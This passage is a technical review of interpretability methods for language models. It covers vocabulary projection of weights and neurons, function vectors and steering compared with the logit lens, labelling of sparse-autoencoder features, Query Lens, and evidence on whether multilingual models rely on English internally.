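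One might expect the opposite, because the value vectors and the output matrix write directly to the residual stream, where projecting to the vocabulary makes most sense. A likely reason is that fine-tuning replaced next-word prediction with a choice between two classes. The model still had to recognise emotional words in its input, but it no longer had to write vectors that raised the scores of such words. A weight's function can therefore change without a readable change in its word list.

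### Singular directions

A layer's weight matrix can be divided into vectors by singular value decomposition as well as by neuron. The decomposition gives pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from and one that it writes to. As Elhelo and Geva (2024) recount in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Millidge and Black (2022) projected these directions to the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting lists of tokens. They did so because most individual neurons in GPT-2 had given incoherent lists, although others had published clear examples.

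Many of the singular directions were readable. One attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first direction of a matrix usually corresponded only to very common or very rare tokens.

The researchers labelled 960 directions by hand, the first 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 feed-forward layers. They counted a direction as readable if 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The share of readable directions rose almost steadily with depth, and most directions in the first five or so layers had no clear theme. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of each feed-forward matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The share of readable directions rose from about 40–50% in the early layers to 80–90% in the later ones, with little difference between the sizes.

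The automatic percentages are probably too high. GPT-3 tended to label incoherent lists with themes they didn't have, and a second prompt that checked its labels caught only some of these errors. The hand labels also showed fewer themes among directions with smaller singular values, while GPT-3's labels did not.

As a baseline, the researchers projected random matrices and saw no themes. This suggests that the themes depend on training, but not that the singular directions are the right units. When two singular values are equal, rotating their directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. A stricter baseline would read random combinations of a matrix's own leading directions. If the resulting word lists were just as coherent, the theme would be a property of the whole subspace rather than of any single direction.

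The leading directions may also leave out much of what a matrix has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compares the singular values of trained models with those expected from random matrices, and finds clear departures among the smallest values as well as the largest.

The researchers also removed individual directions from a late attention head. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a direction whose word list was about fire lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing other directions did. Removing a direction about ice raised that probability. These removals rarely changed the model's answer, however, apparently because several layers do similar work.

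### Inferring what attention heads do

Reading one side of a matrix at a time does not show which input leads to which output. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, examines pairs of tokens instead. It forms the matrix

$$M = W_E\,W_{VO}\,W_U$$

where $W_E$ is the table of input token vectors. This avoids the choice of a right-inverse, because $W_E$ contains vectors that the model actually uses as input.

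For a known relation such as country to capital, MAPS scores a head by the share of example pairs in which the target word ranks near the top of the source word's row. The cutoff was usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing with randomly initialised heads. They tested 20 relations on six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B.

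Elhelo and Geva first compared these scores with the heads' actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.86 for word to antonym, but only 0.45 for work to location and 0.36 for word to last letter. They projected the outputs through the same unembedding matrix, so these correlations show that the weights predict the outputs' word lists. They do not show whether the word lists describe the heads' effects.

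Elhelo and Geva tested that directly by removing heads. The table gives Pythia 12B's accuracy on five of the relations before and after they removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads. The last column gives its accuracy on other relations with the same heads removed.

| Relation | All heads | Without the selected heads | Without random heads | Other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
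| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

This is the best evidence so far that a vocabulary reading of weights can identify what they do. For capitals, the effect was large and specific. For comparatives, removing the heads also did considerable damage elsewhere, so those heads have other functions. In the Llama models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

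MAPS can only confirm relations that someone has thought to test. To look for others, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head lengthens most, relative to their original length, and listed the five words that the head maps each token to. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the list or say that there was none. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20–60% in the early and last ones. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases.

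The result depends heavily on which entries of the matrix one reads. Dar and colleagues read the pairs with the highest scores overall, which favours tokens with long vectors and may cover only a few source words. In GPT-2 XL, those pairs overlapped with the ones MAPS selects by only 1% on average (pairs in both sets divided by pairs in either).

### From a shared theme to a function

A word list for a value vector shows what the neuron would add, but not when it would activate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that only certain contexts switch on. They choose neurons by both the passages that activate them and what the neurons add. Reading an attention head's value-output matrix as words similarly leaves out which positions the head attends to, because the query-key matrix determines those.

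What activates a neuron can look quite different from what it outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". A reader who saw only the activating passages would think the neuron had unrelated functions, and its output alone would not show which facts it helps recall.

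This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation matters. As Zhang and colleagues note, many current models use gated feed-forward layers, such as SwiGLU. In these, the activation is a product of two factors:

$$m_i = \text{SiLU}(h\cdot g_i)\,(h\cdot k_i)$$

The first factor acts as a gate: it is close to zero or slightly negative when $h\cdot g_i$ is negative, and can be large when $h\cdot g_i$ is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron with an open gate may add a positive multiple of $v_i$ or of $-v_i$. Projecting $-v_i$ reverses the word list. If a token's score under $v_i$ is −2, an activation of −3 adds 6 to that token's score, even though the token may be at the bottom of the list for $v_i$.

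The "John" neuron has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so in normal use it adds $-v_i$. A researcher who read the top of the list for $v_i$ would see tokens whose scores the neuron lowers. This problem was much smaller for the models that Geva and colleagues studied, because WikiLM's activations are never negative and GPT-2's never fall below about −0.17. For attention heads, MAPS covers both ends of the ranking, and 20–36% of the heads it classified suppress at least one relation.

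Considering positive and negative activations separately has made some researchers more optimistic about neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable on their own. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, summarises the claim as about 90% of "neuron poles" having one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. For example, a neuron that adds words about fire when positive and about ice when negative would have two poles with one job each.

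Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports reading neurons by what they write in a given context. It supports plain vocabulary projection only indirectly, because Shone and Dunlap read the outputs through the Jacobian lens.

Even with the right sign, the list doesn't account for the final norm. Because of this norm, the same addition changes the scores less when the state is larger, and entropy neurons act mainly by changing the state's size. Geva and colleagues also found a group of value vectors in the upper layers that promote unlikely tokens. These vectors tend to be active when the next token is easy to predict and may help keep an existing prediction in place, a function that a reader would not infer from a list of those tokens.

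The output of early-layer weights is used mainly by later layers, not by the unembedding. For example, an early neuron could mark the end of a clause, and many later heads could use that mark without it ever making any particular word more likely. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general features of this kind, which would explain why fewer of them are readable. They also note that token pairs can't express functions such as tracking position.

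Oskin measured how often a unit has a clear function but no clear word list, in the 125-million-parameter transformer with easily interpreted units. 78% of the feed-forward units' inputs were clean detectors, switching decisively on or off depending on the context. Only 38.7% had an output that the plain unembedding turned into a recognisable category of words. Also counting outputs that were readable through a trained map for each layer raised this to 65.3%, though some of the increase may come from having two chances to find a category. In the last layer, where the map was close to the identity, only about 10% were readable. Oskin attributes this to outputs that make fine adjustments to many tokens at once.

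When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that changes in coordinates between layers are a smaller problem for ordinary neurons. If that holds generally, many early neurons are unreadable because their function does not correspond to a word.

Published examples give a poor idea of how common readable weights are. For attention, Dar and colleagues showed a few hand-picked heads out of 384. For feed-forward layers, they drew examples at random, but only from the roughly 5% of neurons whose key and value lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Selecting examples this way is reasonable for showing that readable neurons exist, but measuring how common they are requires a random sample of all neurons, as in Geva and colleagues' study.

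If a researcher inspects both ends of a list, tries two lenses and keeps the better theme, the random vectors used as a baseline should get the same treatment. As with activations, they should also have the same variance in each direction as the real vectors, and the judges should not know which lists are random.

A correct description of one neuron explains only a small part of a prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on each token. According to inneratom-ai, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons selected in each layer, while leaving one always-active component untouched, raised the loss by 2.9%. When inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models, it found that larger models in four families needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3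 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Reading a single prediction neuron by neuron would therefore mean interpreting hundreds of word lists in every layer, then working out how they combine.

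## Function vectors and autoencoder features that do not project to sensible words

Some directions reliably change what a model writes even though the words they project to look like nonsense. Examples include function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms, and some features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. One likely reason is that much of their effect comes from how later layers process them, which direct projection leaves out.

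### How a function vector works

A language model can pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for example, it will probably continue with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the activations that represents the task.

For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate one task. They then gave the model prompts in which they had shuffled the example answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. In these runs they replaced one head's output with its average $\bar a$ and measured how much the correct answer gained:

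$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{head output} := \bar a) - P(\text{answer})$$

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, function vectors come from the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English-to-French vector added, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". Da Silva and colleagues later tried function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that the vectors'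 effect varied widely, so these results may not carry over to every model.

### Naming an answer and triggering a computation

The same antonym vector works whether the input is "hot" or "big". Apart from the final norm's rescaling, its direct effect on a token's score is the same for every input, so that effect can't favour "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". Later layers have to combine the vector with the input to produce the right answer.

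A direction can encode an answer or trigger a computation that produces one. A direction that encodes "cold" raises the score of "cold" wherever it is added, while one that triggers the antonym task raises the scores of different words in different contexts. The words that the second direction projects to need not include any of them. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, as one would expect if later layers have to carry out the computation.

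A vector can do some of both, for example by raising the scores of all capital cities while later layers select the right one. When Todd and colleagues projected their vectors to the vocabulary, most of the lists contained words of the right kind. To test whether those words were enough to make the vector work, they used an optimizer to build new vectors whose projections matched the original's probabilities, either for its top 100 tokens or for the whole vocabulary. The table shows accuracy on prompts without examples.

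| Task | Some of the top tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong" | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capitalize | "Vanilla", "Copy", "Adapter" | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| Country to capital | "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris" | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| English to French | fragments | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Present to past | "received", "changed", "killed" | 20% | 4% | 7% |
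| Singular to plural | "cards", "stocks", "helmets" | 47% | 23% | 27% |

A vector built to match only a function vector's top words kept much of its effect for naming capital cities, but almost none for antonyms, capitalization and translation into French. Matching scores across the whole vocabulary restored most of the effect on those three tasks. Much of that effect therefore depends on small differences between the scores of thousands of tokens that nobody would read.

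The rebuilt vectors may also have failed because their lengths were wrong. The projection includes the final norm, which discards a vector's length, so a rebuilt vector could project to the right words without having the right length.

### Steering where the lens finds no answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares steering with the logit lens on a larger scale. It tests six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3) on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and first letters. Each task has eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

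Nadaf's vectors are simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. Each is the average residual stream on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the average on the same 15 prompts without them. This difference reflects the task and anything else the examples change, such as the length of the prompt. Nadaf added each vector at several strengths and layers and reported the best result.

Nadaf extracted a vector from one template and used it on another, for 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models. Accuracy usually fell little. On base Llama it stayed at 74% for antonyms and fell from 89% to 79% for past tenses, though it dropped from 83% to 66% for Spanish translation. The vectors therefore capture more than the wording of one template. The cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicted how well one would transfer to the other, explaining at most another 1.1% of the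 variation in accuracy once Nadaf accounted for the task.

To compare steering with the lens, Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct answer was among its top ten tokens on more than 10% of prompts.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

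Nadaf had expected the opposite, that the lens would reveal answers that steering could not produce. The largest gaps were for first letters on instruction-tuned Llama (96% with steering, 4.7% with the lens) and capitals on base Llama (88% and 5.6%). The 88% is for the best of eight templates, and the average was 67%.

Two of the three reverse cases are weak. They come from a task that reverses a sentence's sentiment, for which Nadaf scored the lens only on whether its output leaned positive or negative, so guessing would be right about half the time, far above the 10% threshold. Nadaf also states that steering accuracy always matched or exceeded lens accuracy, but the full results include exceptions. For example, on Spanish translation with base Mistral, lens accuracy was 100% and steering accuracy was 92%.

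The vectors projected to poor word lists even on the tasks where steering worked best. On tasks with over 90% accuracy, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Depending on the model, an average of only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. This measure is strict, because it counts a past-tense verb as wrong if it was not an answer in Nadaf's set. The first-letter vectors were a partial exception, since about 82% of their top tokens on base Llama were single characters, though not the correct ones.

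Nadaf presents these lists as a replication of Todd and colleagues, but Todd and colleagues found sensible words for most tasks. The difference may come from how the vectors were made. Todd and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the answer, while Nadaf subtracted whole states, often in early layers whose coordinates may not suit the unembedding. Neither study tested this explanation. Both support the conclusion that an incoherent list is no reason to think a vector won't work.

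### What the lens was reading

The comparison between steering and the lens is seriously limited because Nadaf applied the lens to the unsteered model's activations, on prompts without examples. In seven of the ten cases where only steering succeeded, the unsteered model answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The logit lens at the last layer is identical to the model's output, so if the lens doesn't find the answer at any layer, the unsteered model wasn't about to write it either. In these cases, the lens may have found no answer because the model had not computed one.

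The other three cases are all first-letter tasks, where the scoring favours steering. Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the generated text, which ran up to five tokens for most tasks and three for first letters. An output that only repeated the input word could therefore count as correct, because the word contains its own first letter. The lens, however, had to rank the answer's first token as the very next one.

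Nadaf also ran a fairer test, reading the activations after steering. For capitals on base Llama, the answer was in the lens's top ten on at most 7.8% of prompts at any later layer. Nadaf concludes that the vector works through a channel invisible to the unembedding. But if the steered model were about to write "Paris", the lens would have to show "Paris" at the last layer. The gap between the 7.8% and steering's 88% success rate suggests that the model usually wrote the capital a token or more later, or used a different token for it than the one Nadaf looked for. (Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.) Measuring steering success and the lens reading on the same token would settle this.

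Steering changed the readings much more on instruction-tuned Mistral, where lens accuracy for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf proposes that vectors write answers into the residual stream in Mistral, while in Llama and Gemma they redirect attention or feed-forward processing. This split does not hold across tasks, because the reading for capitals barely changed on the same Mistral model. Differences in when each model writes its answer could also explain part of the split.

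### Stronger decoders

Nadaf also checked whether the answers were present in a form that the plain unembedding could not read. One check trained a map for each layer that rescales every coordinate of the state and adds an offset:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1+\delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. This closed only one of 14 gaps, and only just, raising lens accuracy for first letters on instruction-tuned Llama from 4.7% to 12.8%. (The same comparison lists ten gaps elsewhere in the study, and Nadaf does not explain the difference.)

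Failure with such a restricted map is weaker evidence than failure with a flexible one, although Nadaf argues the reverse. The map can't move information from one coordinate to another, so it can't undo a rotation, and an answer in rotated coordinates would stay hidden. A full tuned lens would be a stricter test because it can mix coordinates. Nadaf also trained the map to reproduce the final state rather than the final prediction, and it made the readings slightly worse on most of the models.

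For the other check, Nadaf trained a two-layer probe to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on inputs it had not seen. Nadaf also trained a control probe on randomly reassigned answers, to measure how well a probe could do without any real link between input and answer. A gap counted as closed if the real probe's top-ten accuracy was at least 10% and at least 5 points higher than the control's.

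Five of the ten gaps closed. For first letters on instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe reached 91%, against 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried, but the test was very unlikely to detect some of them. Three concern object colours, a task with only about eight answers, so a probe that always lists the common colours will usually have the right one in its top ten. Both probes scored above 80% on this task.

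The probe also did badly on tasks where nearly every input has its own answer. On base Mistral, the logit lens found the past tense on every prompt, and the probe never did. Since the probe can miss an answer that the logit lens finds, its failure on synonyms, another of the five, is weak evidence that the activations lack the answer. On the last of the five, first letters on base Llama, the probe scored 33% and the control 31%.

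### Labels for autoencoder features

SAE features raise the same problem in a setting where researchers rely on word lists routinely. An SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream has the form

$$\hat h = \sum_i f(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each feature has an encoder direction $k_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $v_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction. Because a model can have millions of features, researchers use other language models to label them. Most labels summarize the texts on which a feature is most active. Another method, which takes less compute, projects $v_i$ to the vocabulary and summarizes the top tokens. Bloom and Lin described this method in their 2024 post *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*.

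*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. It also tested a third kind, based on the tokens whose scores change most when the model runs with the feature amplified.

They tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first set, by any margin. In the output test, they generated one set of text while amplifying the feature and two more while amplifying other features chosen at random. Another language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

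Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from projection or amplification did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. On the input test, though, the gap was often small. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both tests. Projection predicted a feature's effect on the output less well in early layers.

The text that activates a feature can differ in topic from the words the feature promotes, and the two can still make sense together. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and promoted words about war. The combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be clear from either label alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests.

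| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The projection gives a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Since these features had already passed both tests, agreement among all features is probably lower. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in 2025 that features that are informative about a model's input rarely also steer its output. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore be accurate but still poorly predict what amplifying the feature does.

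Word lists can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features seem "dead" because no text in a large dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of these features in Gemma and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, using the words from projection and amplification. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and one word were enough. Trying the same number of random words would show how much of this success depended on the lists.

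### Query Lens

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include the response of later layers in the projection. When a feature adds $v$ to the residual stream, part of the effect goes straight to the unembedding. The rest arises because later attention and feed-forward blocks receive a changed input and change their own updates. For a small change, a matrix $J_k$ of derivatives describes how block $k$ responds. Passing through that block turns $v$ into $v + vJ_k$, so the effect on the scores after all the later blocks is

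$$\text{scores} = v\,\Big[\prod_{k}(I+J_k)\Big]\,W_U$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting every $J_k$ to zero leaves $vW_U$, the ordinary projection.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the token vectors were A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (2, 2). A feature that writes (1, 0) gives them direct scores of 1, 0 and 2, so C comes first. If a later block responds to the feature by adding (−3, 2), the total becomes (−2, 2) and the scores become −2, 2 and 0. B now comes first, although it came last in the direct projection.

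A second version of the method works backwards from the encoder direction to find the input tokens that would most increase the feature's activation if they replaced the current token. The derivatives it uses depend on the prompt, so Lee and colleagues compute them over a sample of about 33,000 tokens of text. In GPT-2 Small, three different samples produced much the same word lists.

To test the output version, Lee and colleagues amplified each feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The output score is the share of these tokens that appear in the output version's top 25. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the input version's top 25.

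| Model | Output score, direct projection → Query Lens | Input score, direct projection → Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% → 15.2% | 7.8% → 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% → 10.6% | 0.7% → 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% → 9.3% | 1.7% → 14.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 8.3% → 9.4% | 1.9% → 21.7% |

The gain is large for inputs and modest for outputs. In GPT-2 Small, Query Lens predicts about 3.8 of the 25 most promoted tokens, compared with 3.1 for direct projection. Its lists are also more coherent. A language model rated them from 0 to 10, and the average in Qwen was 7.0, compared with 5.1 for direct projection. But the lists in Qwen miss about 90% of the promoted tokens, so even a coherent list could mislead readers about what the feature does.

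A tuned lens did no better than direct projection on the output score. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lens being trained on whole states, which differ from single features in size and structure. They also kept the tuned lens's constant term when projecting features, which adds the same set of scores to every feature's list.

The benefit of Query Lens depends on depth. In another test on Gemma 3 1B, with a smaller SAE, it raised the output score at layer 7 from 1.0% with direct projection to 4.6%, but lowered it at layer 22, near the output, from 18.3% to 15.6%. With few layers left, the direct effect dominates, and the derivatives add variation between prompts but little useful information. A simpler version of Query Lens, which ignores how later blocks respond to one another's changes, matched or beat the full method at all four layers tested.

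Lee and colleagues tested the method on SAE features but not on function vectors, for which it may be less suitable. Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, while Nadaf multiplied vectors by as much as five. Combining results over many prompts would also hide how an antonym vector's effect depends on the input. Computing the derivatives one prompt at a time would avoid this, and would show whether the vector raises the model's score for "cold" after "hot" and for "small" after "big".

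## Whether multilingual models think in English

Developers train many language models mostly on English, yet these models also work well in other languages. They might do this by translating a question into English, finding the answer and translating it back. The logit lens ranks English words first in the middle layers of several models, even when the prompt and the answer are both in other languages. This seems to support the translation explanation, but a model whose concepts belonged to no language could produce the same rankings if its unembedding matrix favoured English tokens.

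### The English phase in Llama 2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The models' training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that was still 2.6 billion Chinese tokens.

The experiments used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate, such as "fleur" ("花", "flower"). In the repetition task, the model copies a Chinese word after four examples of copying. In the fill-in task, it supplies the missing word in a sentence, such as "ball" in a sentence about something people use to play soccer and basketball.

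The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from the lens. They repeated the tasks in German, French and Russian, where many words take several tokens. There, a language's score is the total probability of every token that could begin the right word $w$:

$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{Start}(w)} P(t)$$

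For "flower", these tokens include "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", with and without a leading space. To distinguish the languages, the researchers left out words that begin with the same token as their English translation. The sum can still be too high, since "f" also begins many other English words.

When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, neither English nor Chinese received noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The entropy was about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, and the entropy fell to 1–2 bits. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. Mistral 7B and the smaller versions of Llama 2 showed the same order.

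The main exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language has its own single-token words. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French and 13% of the Russian ones. The Estonian results don't fit this explanation well, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task.

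### A concept space closer to English

Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama 2 thinks in English. They also measured how closely the state $h$ aligns with the token vectors $u_t$, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

This "token energy" stayed around 20% until about layer 70 and rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. Much of the middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the next token's score, and the word list does not describe them.

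In their interpretation, the early layers combine the input into larger units, the middle layers hold a concept together with its context and the target language, and the last layers turn the concept into a word. The concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English is a pivot in meaning, but the model does not first produce an English word and then translate it. Later papers often drop this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, cites the study among its evidence for "English-thinking".

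### How a language-neutral concept could decode as English

Even "closer to English" may be too strong, because the logit lens measures scores rather than distances. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, raises this concern about the multilingual results in the paper it reviews, by Gurnee and colleagues. The same concern applies equally to the logit lens.

The argument's premise is that translations probably have similar token vectors, which differ mainly in a language component. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. Let "flower" be (1.2, 1.2) and "花" be (1, −1). Both vectors make the same angle with the concept axis, but the English one is 20% longer.

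A language-neutral state such as (5, 0) then gives "flower" a score of 6 and "花" a score of 5, so the English word is 2.7 times as likely. If later layers add the target language and the state becomes (5, −1), the scores are 4.8 and 6, so the Chinese word becomes more likely. The lens would show English followed by Chinese, although the state never contained anything English.

The review suggests that English vectors might be longer because English tokens are more common. In Llama 2 70B, token vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, about 15% of the average. If two translations would each score 10 with vectors of equal length, a 15% longer English vector would score 11.5, making the English translation about 4.5 times as likely as the other. These figures cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't show whether English vectors are longer. A constant component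 that raises the scores of common tokens, like the one Macocco and colleagues found in several models, could also favor English.

Researchers can test whether token frequency or vector length explains English's lead by repeating the readout on translation pairs whose tokens are about equally common and have vectors of equal length. If English still leads, neither is likely to be the reason. Subtracting the average readout at each layer is less suitable, because it would also remove any real English component that all the states share.

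A more decisive test would remove the English component from the middle layers while leaving the concept in place. Researchers could estimate that component from the average difference between the vectors for English tokens and those for their translations. If later layers rely on an English representation, the model should then make more mistakes in Chinese. If only the unembedding favours English, the intervention should have little effect, because the middle-layer states have no English component.

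### Models trained on more Japanese and Chinese

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three 13-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Swallow is Llama 2 with additional training, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The table shows which language the logit lens favoured in the middle layers. The French and Chinese columns are for the fill-in task.

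| Model | English / Japanese in training | Answer in Japanese | Answer in French | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% / 0.1% | English | English | English |
| Swallow | 10% / 90% (additional training) | both | both, English higher | both, English higher |
| LLM-jp | 50% / 50% | mostly Japanese | English above Japanese | Japanese above English |

To score words of several tokens, Zhong and colleagues fed in one token at a time and multiplied the lens's probabilities. Scoring only a first token such as "f" would count every word that begins with it. They also chose words that are written differently in Chinese and Japanese.

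The favoured language follows the training data, but this doesn't separate the two accounts, because training on more Japanese could also lengthen the Japanese token vectors. The result for LLM-jp is more informative. The same unembedding matrix favoured English for French answers and Japanese for Chinese answers, so fixed differences in vector length can't be the whole explanation, and something in the state must have changed. That could be the language in which the model works, or a component for the target language added to a neutral concept. If Chinese and Japanese tokens have similar vectors, a component that raises the scores of Chinese words would also raise those of Japanese words.

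Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers depend on culture, such as the month in which the school year starts in Japan (April). The middle layers favoured answers that fitted the culture of the model's internal language, and later layers moved towards the correct answer. This is harder to explain as an effect of the unembedding, because longer unembedding vectors for English words could not by themselves turn April into another month. But the set of questions was small, and an early wrong answer may have a cause other than English.

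There is less evidence for Chinese-centred models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning that models write before an answer. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted to English tokens earlier than two models adapted for Japanese, but the lens also showed many Chinese tokens for it. The study classifies tokens only as English or non-English because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and it treats the lens results as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

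Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* that reasoning models' internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match the English pattern. They interpret this as a sign of an English-centred pathway, but a language-neutral pathway would also look similar in every language, including English.

### A measure that leaves out the unembedding

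If the unembedding causes the preference for English, a method that doesn't use the unembedding should find less English in the same states. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) made this comparison in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. They collected states from text in each candidate language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each language as a cloud of points at each layer. The mixture model gives a new state a probability for each language based on how close the state is to each cloud. For the lenses, they generated short continuations from the middle layers and used a separate program to identify their language.

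On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the mixture model did. The gap was especially large for Llama 3.1, where the mixture model already favoured the language of the question between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The tuned lens also favoured that language, but Wendler and colleagues had avoided using the tuned lens because its training could hide an English stage.

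English still appeared in some models under the mixture model. In Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual, many states moved temporarily into the English cloud. In Llama 2, some states moved to English and others to different languages, while in the more multilingual Apertus almost all such moves were to languages other than English. The unembedding can't explain the moves to English in Aya 23 and Llama 2. In OLMo 2, the states stayed clearly separated by language under the mixture model, although the logit lens still showed some English.

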